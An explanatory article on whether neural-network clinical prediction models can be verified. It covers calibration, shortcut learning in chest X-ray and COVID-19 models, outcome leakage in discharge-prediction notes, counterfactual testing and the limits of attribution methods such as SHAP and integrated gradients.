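# Can neural networks be made interpretable enough to verify them for high-stakes clinical predictions?

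## What it means to verify a clinical prediction model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that turns data about a patient into a probability. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a condition now, and a prognostic model estimates the chance that it will develop. The data may be a few numbers, such as age and blood results, or an X-ray, a heart tracing, or years of hospital notes. Doctors use the probability to decide whether to operate, refer, order another test or send someone home. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its running example, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Many surgeons choose advanced cancer surgery when the estimate is 10% or higher and a conservative operation when it is below that.

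Verifying a clinical prediction model means checking, before use, that it meets a stated requirement. This is harder for a neural network, because people cannot tell from its workings why it gave one patient a 4% risk and another a 40% risk.

### How a network computes

Logistic regression, the traditional method, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. A neural network repeats a similar operation many times. Its basic unit, a node, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a threshold function. One common threshold function changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

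Suppose a node gives a weight of 0.5 to lactate (a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen) and −0.02 to systolic blood pressure, then adds a constant of 0.3. For a patient with a lactate of 4 and a pressure of 90, the sum is 2.0 − 1.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the node passes on 0.5. At a pressure of 130, the sum drops to −0.3 and the node passes on 0.

The nodes are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the patient's data, each later layer works on the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layer produces the probabilities. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer. The network receives a mammogram as a grid of numbers and assigns it to one of four density categories. The developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in testing its four-category grade matched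 expert assessment 77% of the time.

Training a neural network starts with arbitrary weights and runs the network on patients whose diagnosis or outcome the developers already know. A program measures the error in the network's output, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with more patients, thousands or millions of times. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that most such training aims only to minimise error, and that correlation alone can achieve this. Ordinary training therefore does not favour a medically sound reason over an accidental one that predicts equally well.

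### Why the weights are not the reasons

Anyone with the file can print every weight in the mammogram network and, given enough years, recompute any of its outputs by hand. Erasmus and colleagues argue that the weights and the numbers in the image already explain the output in a sense that philosophers of science accept, because the output can be deduced from them. Extra complexity makes this explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation, and on their account the real objection to networks is that difficulty.

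Most of a neural network's weights are hard to interpret because they apply to quantities without names. In logistic regression, a weight belongs to a named input such as age or lactate. In the ninth layer of a network, a weight multiplies the output of a node in the eighth, which depends on nodes in the seventh, and so on back to the pixels, and nobody has decided what that output represents. Lipton asks whether a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and whether each part has its own meaning, as a branch of a decision tree might mean "diastolic blood pressure over 150". A large network fails the first test and appears to fail the second.

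Simple models can also be hard to interpret. A decision tree can be too deep for a reader to follow, and even one weight in a short linear formula can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says a model can be a black box either because its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because a company keeps it secret. Publishing a model removes the secrecy, but people still cannot follow a function that is too complicated.

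### Ranking patients and stating their risk

Accuracy has at least two parts, ranking and calibration, and a model can have one without the other. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 have or develop the condition.

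Take an invented model that predicts wound infection in 1,000 surgical patients and sorts them into three groups.

| Patients | Risk the model states | Infections | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2% | 7 | 1% |
| 200 | 20% | 20 | 10% |
| 100 | 80% | 40 | 40% |

Across all pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient, the infected patient has the higher stated risk in 78% of pairs and the same stated risk in 17%. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.87, so the model ranks patients well. But every stated risk is twice the true risk. A surgeon who gives extra antibiotics to anyone above 15% would treat 300 patients based on the model's risks and 100 based on the true ones. Halving all the stated risks would fix the calibration without changing the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

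Real models have the same fault. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two formulas for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers had tested on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overstated their risk. At the usual risk threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

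Calibration also depends on where a model is used. A model built in a hospital where a disease is common will tend to overstate risk in a clinic where it is rare. Researchers still neglect calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, notes that appraisals of machine-learning models across medicine find calibration missing more often than any other performance measure.

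### Three requirements

"Verified" can mean that a model meets any of three requirements:

1. It is accurate enough in the patients it will meet.
2. It obeys a stated rule on every input.
3. It relies on medically sound evidence.

Accuracy is an average over a population, and researchers check it by running the finished model on patients from hospitals or periods not used to build it (external validation). In 894 women whose data ADNEX's developers had not used, the model's AUROC was 0.91. How much accuracy is enough depends on how much harm the errors do. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that correctly treats a malignant tumour, and clinicians from different countries have proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Because someone must first weigh the false alarms against the missed cancers, Van Calster and colleagues,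 in the 2024 guidance, do not accept that good discrimination and calibration make a model fit to guide ovarian surgery.

A rule, by contrast, must hold for every input. It might require that a higher lactate, with everything else equal, never lowers the predicted risk of death, or that an imperceptible change to a scan never changes the diagnosis. Testing on patients can show that a model violates such a rule but can hardly show that it always follows it, because a test covers only some of the possible inputs. A model can also follow a rule without being accurate. A program that returns 5% for everybody follows both of these rules, and its average prediction is correct where 5% of patients have the condition, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

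The requirement for sound evidence concerns how a model reaches its prediction. Suppose a network predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, almost entirely from whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture. Doctors order cultures when they suspect sepsis. If they are often right, the network will meet the accuracy requirement in every hospital with the same habits, because it will rank patients well and its stated risks will match the observed rates. But it will fail the evidence requirement, because the order only reflects what the doctor already suspects, and the patients who most need the warning, those whose sepsis nobody suspects, will get low scores.

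The example is invented but plausible. *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt's 2026 student essay for Santa Clara University's ethics centre, describes a 2021 investigation which found that a sepsis model from the software company Epic relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis. The investigators also found the model less accurate than Epic had claimed, so it only partly illustrates how a model can get good results for bad reasons. Lipton cites a closer example, a pneumonia model that scored asthma as protective.

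### Explanations and whether they are faithful

Researchers use inconsistent terms for the work of finding out what a network relied on. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability had no formal technical meaning, and a decade later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. Lipton treats explanation after the fact as one kind of interpretability. Rudin distinguishes an interpretable model, whose form its designers have constrained so that people can use or understand it, from an explanation, which is a second model that imitates a black box. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, argues that they are distinct requirements, but defines them differently from Rudin. According to FinRegLab's *Psychological Foundations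 of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the NIST paper, NIST uses "explainability" to mean describing the process behind an output and "interpretability" to mean putting the output in context for the person who uses it.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction, produced by a separate method after the model is trained. The distinction matters for verification because a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can therefore be wrong about it.

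Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text, but highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached any answer. A doctor who finds an explanation medically reasonable has also measured only its plausibility. A checker needs a faithful explanation precisely when the model is bad, and that explanation ought to look unreasonable.

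Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful, since a perfect one would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while misrepresenting how the model produces them. In her criminal justice example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model that uses race could reproduce many of those predictions and "explain" them by a factor the first model never used. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires it to follow the same steps.

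Since researchers cannot observe a network's reasons directly, they measure faithfulness by proxy, and the proxies can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two common tests for an explanation that picks certain words as the important ones. Write $s(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its answer on the full text $x$, $x^{R}$ for the text with only the picked words $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the text without them:

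$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

Sufficiency is how far the predicted probability falls when the network is given only the words an explanation picks, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those words are removed. A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. Suppose a note contains both "fever" and "rigors", either word is enough for the network to predict infection at 0.9, and the explanation picks only "fever". Sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is ideal. Comprehensiveness is also 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which is a failure, because "rigors" alone keeps the prediction at 0.9. The explanation is faithful if we take it to mean that "fever" was enough for the prediction, but not if we take it to mean that the network needed "fever".

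Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strictly faithful explanation method will probably never be found, and that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Before anyone uses an explanation method as evidence about a clinical model, they therefore need evidence that the method is faithful enough for that model and its inputs.

### Two positions

Some people think neural networks are black boxes and will remain so, and that hospitals should judge them by measured results in patients. Erasmus and colleagues count the bioethicist Alex John London among those who see no special problem in this, because human decision-makers raise similar issues. On this view, a network must be accurate in the right patients, and meeting the demand for sound evidence is desirable at most.

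The other view is that good results without understanding are not enough when lives depend on the answer, and that understanding is achievable. Rudin proposes building interpretable models from the start, and wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Others hope to decode neural networks. They are encouraged by cases, cited in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where researchers found evidence of genuine algorithms inside a trained model.

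## Shortcuts in medical networks and how altered inputs expose them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no sound medical link to it, such as a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Networks learn shortcuts because training strengthens any feature that lowers the error, whether or not it is medically relevant.

Take an invented set of 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. A technician's metal marker shows on 450 of the 500 X-rays with pneumonia and on 50 of the 500 without. A shadow on the lung shows on 350 and 100. A very small model receives these two features as inputs, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Its weights start at zero, so at first it gives every patient a 50% risk. Training then changes the weight of input $j$ in proportion to

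$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-p_i)\,x_{ij},$$

where $N$ is the number of patients, $x_{ij}$ is patient $i$'s value for that input, $p_i$ is the predicted risk, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. For the marker this comes to (450 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.2, and for the shadow to (350 × 0.5 − 100 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.125. The first adjustment therefore raises the marker's weight 1.6 times as much as the shadow's. Nothing in the formula refers to medicine. At a hospital that puts the marker on every X-ray, the marker would be useless.

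Real networks also tend to favour features that are simple to compute, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. A marker is simpler to compute than a faint shadow. Developers usually test a network on patients held back from the same data, so the shortcut works on the test patients too and the measured accuracy stays high.

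### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in real hospitals in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, Mount Sinai in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai had sicker patients, many too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and its labels also counted cases where a radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

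A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. It did worse on each hospital separately (0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at NIH) than on the two combined. This is because in roughly three-quarters of the pairs that AUROC compares in the combined set, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked the patients by hospital alone, the AUROC was 0.861.

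A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two hospitals. The metal markers that show left and right helped, but covering them would not have been enough. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

The team then built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals, keeping the overall rate at 5%.

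| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, new patients from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored at the hospitals it was trained on, while its results in Indiana got worse or stayed below those of the balanced version. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia. Networks trained at a single hospital showed no clear drop in Indiana, but there were too few cases to rule one out.

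A more extreme case came in 2020, when several groups reported networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources separated positives from negatives perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks with 408 positive X-rays from figures in scientific publications and other online sources, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

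DeGrave and colleagues tested whether something other than shortcuts could explain the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it. Heat maps, which colour the pixels that most influenced a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs but also text markers, image edges and shoulders.

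Cropping the images does not stop networks from learning shortcuts. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, networks that received only the lung area still learned to tell the image sources apart, even with several other known differences between the sources removed.

Some shortcuts work at every hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse itself. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) cites studies that found networks relying on these drains. Such a network can score well wherever doctors use drains, because most of the positive X-rays show patients already under treatment. But it may miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department. Testing the network at an outside hospital with the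 same mix of X-rays would not reveal this fault.

A true association can also be a shortcut. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts Are Bad Even for AI*, DeGrave gives the example of a network that detects from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and raises its estimate of COVID-19 risk because older people have the disease more often. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age, and believes the network has found something in the lungs, would count age twice.

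### Clinical notes that reveal the outcome

The usual shortcut in hospital records is leakage, meaning that the input reveals the outcome. Suppose a model must predict on the day of surgery whether a patient will go home the next day. If a note from that day includes "likely home tomorrow", the model can repeat the surgeon's plan without learning anything about recovery. Deleting notes dated after the surgery would not remove that sentence. As with the blood culture in the sepsis example, the model only returns what the doctor already thinks.

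Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, tried to find and suppress such phrases. They used records of 1,956 planned spine operations at one medical centre, 438 of which led to discharge the next day. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a language network already trained on medical text, to predict those discharges, and used SHAP, an attribution method, to score each word's contribution to the predictions. "Discharge", "dc" and expressions about leaving soon scored among the highest. The researchers masked high-scoring words in the training notes if they were also on a list of discharge terms, then retrained the network. They left the test notes unchanged.

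| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges found | 68% | 57% |
| Share of discharge predictions that were right | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. After masking, the network's predictions were more cautious and its probabilities more accurate, but its ranking was slightly worse. A small loss of AUROC is expected after removing an informative but improper clue. However, Cho and colleagues did not mask random words for comparison, so the changes might come from masking in general. They also acknowledge that some of the masked language may be legitimate planning, and that a masked word can be inferred from its neighbours. Leaving out the notes may have been their simplest remedy, because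 a model that used only coded data, such as procedures and demographics, had an AUROC of 0.95.

The rule for choosing notes may itself reveal how long patients stayed. For patients who went home the next day, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For the others, they describe removing notes from the day before discharge onwards, which could leave notes from several days on the ward. Any mention of a second or third day would then indicate a longer stay.

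The same group's *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) reports the same before-and-after results for the language network and appears to use the same patients, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds models that combine notes with coded data. Before masking, the best of the basic models correctly predicted 51 of 70 next-day discharges, with 17 false alarms. After masking, three of the four models predicted no discharges at the usual 50% threshold, although their AUROCs were still about 0.9.

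Cho and colleagues attribute this collapse to the masking, but their own results suggest that it happened because fewer patients in that evaluation went home the next day. The models predicted "stays" for everyone and were right 96% of the time, so only about 4% of patients went home the next day, compared with 22% in the evaluation before masking. A rarer outcome would push the predicted probabilities below 50% even without masking. It would also lower the Brier score, so the scores from the two evaluations are not comparable.

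### The counterfactual test

A drop in accuracy at another hospital, or a heat map that highlights a marker, gives grounds for suspicion. A more direct way to find out whether a network uses a feature is to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes. The altered copy of the patient's data is a counterfactual. The test has four steps:

1. Name a suspected cause.
2. Copy the patient's data and change only that.
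3. Run the network on both versions and record the difference in output.
4. Make irrelevant changes of the same size, to learn how much the output moves anyway.

DeGrave and colleagues suspected that a network was using text markers on X-rays to predict COVID-19, so they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. They measured the output in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. Swapping the markers raised the negative image's log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and lowered the positive image's by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's output more.

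They tested the shoulders in the same way. Shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive images, and moving them to the top corners of a negative image multiplied its predicted odds of being positive by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that a marker or a shoulder can drive the prediction, but not for how many patients it does.

Sometimes a tester can alter the patient instead of the image. DeGrave describes a skin-cancer product approved for sale in Europe that relied partly on gentian violet, the ink surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators discovered this by comparing the product's output on photographs taken before and after they applied the ink to a patient's skin. Little else could have changed between the two photographs.

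### When the editor changes too much

Adding a disease to an X-ray is harder than adding ink to skin. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an image editor that adds a finding to a real chest X-ray from a short description such as "right upper lobe mass". Two radiologists, one still in training, each judged 400 edited images and found 93% of them realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that should have contained them, and the team dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules.

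The researchers then took X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal and made six copies of each, adding a different finding to each copy. They ran four published networks on all of them. In every network, adding one finding changed the predictions for the others. For example, adding pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the networks use one illness as a shortcut to another, so people who look generally sicker get higher scores for everything.

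That conclusion holds only if the editor added nothing beyond the requested finding, and often it added more. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images with added oedema, which is plausible because heart failure often causes both. But they also saw one in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other findings. If a network's prediction of an enlarged heart rises after someone adds a lung mass, the prediction may therefore be correct. This explains the hernia result less easily, but the editor may also leave traces that networks can detect even though people cannot see them. The radiologists judged no unedited X-rays for comparison, so the realism figure may also be too high. A useful control would be to pass X-rays through the editor without adding a disease, as DeGrave's team did with random patches.

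Cooke and colleagues found better evidence by training a new network on a mixture of real and edited images. Compared with a network trained on the same real data alone, its AUROC was 3% to 19% higher on the two collections closest to its training data, and 1% to 11% higher for five of six findings on X-rays from elsewhere. These gains were on real patients, so an artefact in edited test images cannot explain them. However, each edited image had only one added disease, and the new network learned to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

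### Causes nobody suspected

A counterfactual test covers only the causes someone has thought of. In the pneumonia study, a network could tell X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues found out why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. People may not notice other cues at all. DeGrave notes that networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors find difficult, and that researchers have only partly explained how.

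A negative result can also mislead. If either of two markers is enough to produce the prediction, as with "fever" and "rigors" earlier, removing them one at a time won't change it, and a tester may wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

One response is to have a generative network alter an image until it looks like the opposite diagnosis, and then examine what changed. DeGrave and colleagues did this with COVID-19 X-rays. Their generator changed the opacity of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but it also added or removed text markers and altered the image borders. Because the generator had learned the differences between the two collections without reference to the diagnostic networks, the team checked whether those networks reversed their predictions on the altered images. They did, so the alterations included the features the networks relied on, though not every alteration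 necessarily mattered.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, applied the idea to five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. A generative model produced counterfactual versions of the lesions, and dermatologists described the differences in medical terms. According to *More than skin deep* (2024), an account of the work by the University of Washington's Allen School, the researchers looked for both factors that dermatologists consider clinically significant and places where the classifiers go wrong. The doctors did not have to guess in advance what influenced the classifiers, but they still had to notice it in the images, and the generative model had to be able to draw it.

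Another approach checks the data before anyone trains a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that are each trained to respond to one named shortcut, such as image sharpness. If one of these detectors can separate the positive from the negative images in a collection, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an openly available set of COVID-19 X-rays, and neither in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. This method, too, requires someone to name the shortcut first.

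### Explanations that must predict

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, extend the test from single features to whole explanations. They define an explanation as a plain-language description of what a model does that lets people predict its output on new inputs of a stated kind. By this definition, a heat map is a measurement and not yet an explanation. The statement "The network gives a higher risk when tumour cells invade fat" is an explanation, because a single image could contradict it.

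Schirris and colleagues tested a published network that estimates the risk from colorectal cancer using microscope images of tissue. Its developers' analyses suggested that it gave higher scores to aggressive tumours and to tumours growing into fat, and lower scores to well-organised tissue and tissue containing immune cells. Schirris and colleagues moved a small window across the slides so that one of these features gradually came into view, and recorded how the score changed. Fat cells among tumour cells consistently raised it, as the analyses predicted. Healthy glands also raised it, although the analyses predicted they would lower it. Immune cells raised it in the example shown, but coincided with low scores in many other places. The method uses only real images, but it can't change one feature in isolation because tissue leaves the view on one side as it enters on the other.

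To test the explanation quantitatively, the team had GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, describe 132 image patches and then use the explanation to predict whether the network had scored each one high or low. The AUROC here measures how well those predictions match the network's output, not patients' outcomes.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | The 29 with the most extreme scores |
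|---|---|---|
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| "Tumour cells raise the score, immune cells lower it" | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The same rule reversed | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| An irrelevant rule about camels and cows | 0.55 | 0.60 |

On ordinary patches, a medically reasonable explanation predicted the network's behaviour only slightly better than a rule about camels, and the detailed version did no better than the one-line version. The poor result may be partly due to GPT-4o, which was not built to read tissue slides. The experiment also covers only one network and a few slides. Still, this kind of score measures how faithful an explanation is to the network's outputs, which a doctor's approval cannot do.

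### Repairing a shortcut

Finding a shortcut is useful mainly if developers can remove it. Delzer and Bender compared five ways to repair image networks when there are few images and a very strong shortcut, conditions they considered realistic for medicine. One method retrains the network's last layer on a small, balanced set of images. Another penalises the network for responding to the shortcut. A third, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), adds counterfactual images to the training data, much as Cooke's team did. Methods that use explanations of the network generally did better than the others, and CFKD improved results most consistently. Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, so a comparison by an unconnected group would carry more weight.

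All the methods except CFKD require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. People rarely have time to label the images by hand. A program called SpRAy can do it automatically by sorting images by the pattern of their heat maps, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut.

The same shortage makes a repair hard to check. Suppose a developer has 100 X-rays with pneumonia for choosing between repaired versions of a network, and a marker appears on 98 of them. A version that classifies the other two correctly may have learned to use the lungs, or it may have been right by chance. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made the choice of model and settings unreliable.

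## Heat maps and feature scores as a check on the network

Attribution methods can help a tester decide what to alter first in a patient's data, because they give each input (a pixel, a word, a laboratory value) a score for its part in one prediction. On an image, these scores form a heat map.

Many developers also treat a sensible-looking heat map as evidence that a network is sound. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. They judged that 93% focused wholly or partly on the lungs or chest, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. But the network had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so the review did not test whether the maps look worse when the network is wrong.

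### Calculating a score

The simplest score for an input $x_j$ is the gradient of the network's output $f$,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

which is the rate at which the output would change if that input changed very slightly and the others stayed the same.

Integrated gradients compares the patient's data $x$ with a baseline $\bar{x}$, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

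$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-\bar{x}_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Start from the baseline, switch the inputs to the patient's values one at a time, and record how much each switch changes the output. The changes depend on the order of the switches, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

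$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $f(S)$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have the patient's values and the rest have baseline values. Each extra input doubles the number of possible sets, so SHAP, the method that picked out "discharge" in the surgical notes, usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample of sets. LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of the patient's data, fits a linear formula to the network's outputs on them, and uses the formula's weights as scores.

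### Four results for one X-ray

Take an invented network with two inputs. The first, $a$, is the density of a shadow on the lung, from 0 to 1. The second, $m$, is 1 if the scanner has left a mark on the image and 0 if not. The output is

$$f(a,m)=1-\max(0,\;1-a-2m).$$

The output rises with both inputs, twice as fast with the mark, until it reaches 1 and stays there. For a patient with $a=0.8$ and $m=1$, the expression $1-a-2m$ is −1.8, so the output is 1. At the baseline, both inputs are 0 and so is the output.

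- **Gradients.** The output is already at its ceiling, so a tiny change in either input has no effect. The scores are 0 and 0.
- **Integrated gradients.** On the way from the baseline to the patient, the output reaches its ceiling after 1/2.8, or about 36%, of the distance. Until then the gradient is 1 for the shadow and 2 for the mark, and afterwards it is 0 for both. The shadow scores 0.8 × 0.36 × 1 ≈ 0.29 and the mark 1 × 0.36 × 2 ≈ 0.71.
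- **Shapley values.** If the shadow comes first, it adds 0.8 and the mark adds the remaining 0.2. If the mark comes first, it adds 1 and the shadow adds nothing. The averages are 0.4 for the shadow and 0.6 for the mark.

A counterfactual test gives a fourth result. Removing only the shadow leaves the output at 1, and removing only the mark lowers it to 0.8.

| Calculation | Shadow | Mark | What it measures |
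|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | Effect of a tiny change from the patient's values |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.71 | Effect of raising both inputs together from zero |
| Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.6 | Average effect of adding each input, over both orders |
| Removing one input | 0 | 0.2 | Effect of setting that input alone to zero |

All four calculations are correct. They disagree because they measure the effects of different changes. Someone who saw only the gradients might conclude that the network ignores the mark, although the mark alone would give a patient with clear lungs an output of 1.

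The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of method. Suppose the tester's hospital marks every X-ray, and the tester uses a normal one as the baseline, with $a=0$ and $m=1$. The output is then 1 for both the baseline and the patient, and integrated gradients and Shapley values are zero for both inputs. The scores no longer show that the network relies on the mark, although it relies on it as much as before.

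### The impossibility result

Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the patient and its output for the baseline (1 in the example). Both are also linear, meaning that if a network only adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores with these two properties cannot, in general, show how a network responds to changes near the patient's own values.

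Three invented models of the risk of death show why. Each predicts risk from lactate alone, and the risk changes linearly between the values shown. The patient's lactate is 4 and the baseline is 1.

| Model | Lactate 1 | Lactate 3 | Lactate 4 | Lactate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Any complete method must give lactate a score of 0.2 in all three models, because the risk is 30% for the patient and 10% at the baseline. But if the patient's lactate rises slightly, the risk stays the same in A, rises in B and falls in C. A doctor who takes a positive score to mean that more lactate raises the risk would be right only about B.

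The theorem extends this to any pair of behaviours. Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether a network has the first behaviour or the second. Let specificity be the user's chance of recognising the first and sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each measured on the network where the user does worst. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin.

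The proof makes two assumptions. First, the input can take a range of values around the patient's, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the type of model can combine any behaviour near the patient with other straight-line pieces further away, as the lactate models do. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but linear formulas, which most attribution methods describe correctly, cannot.

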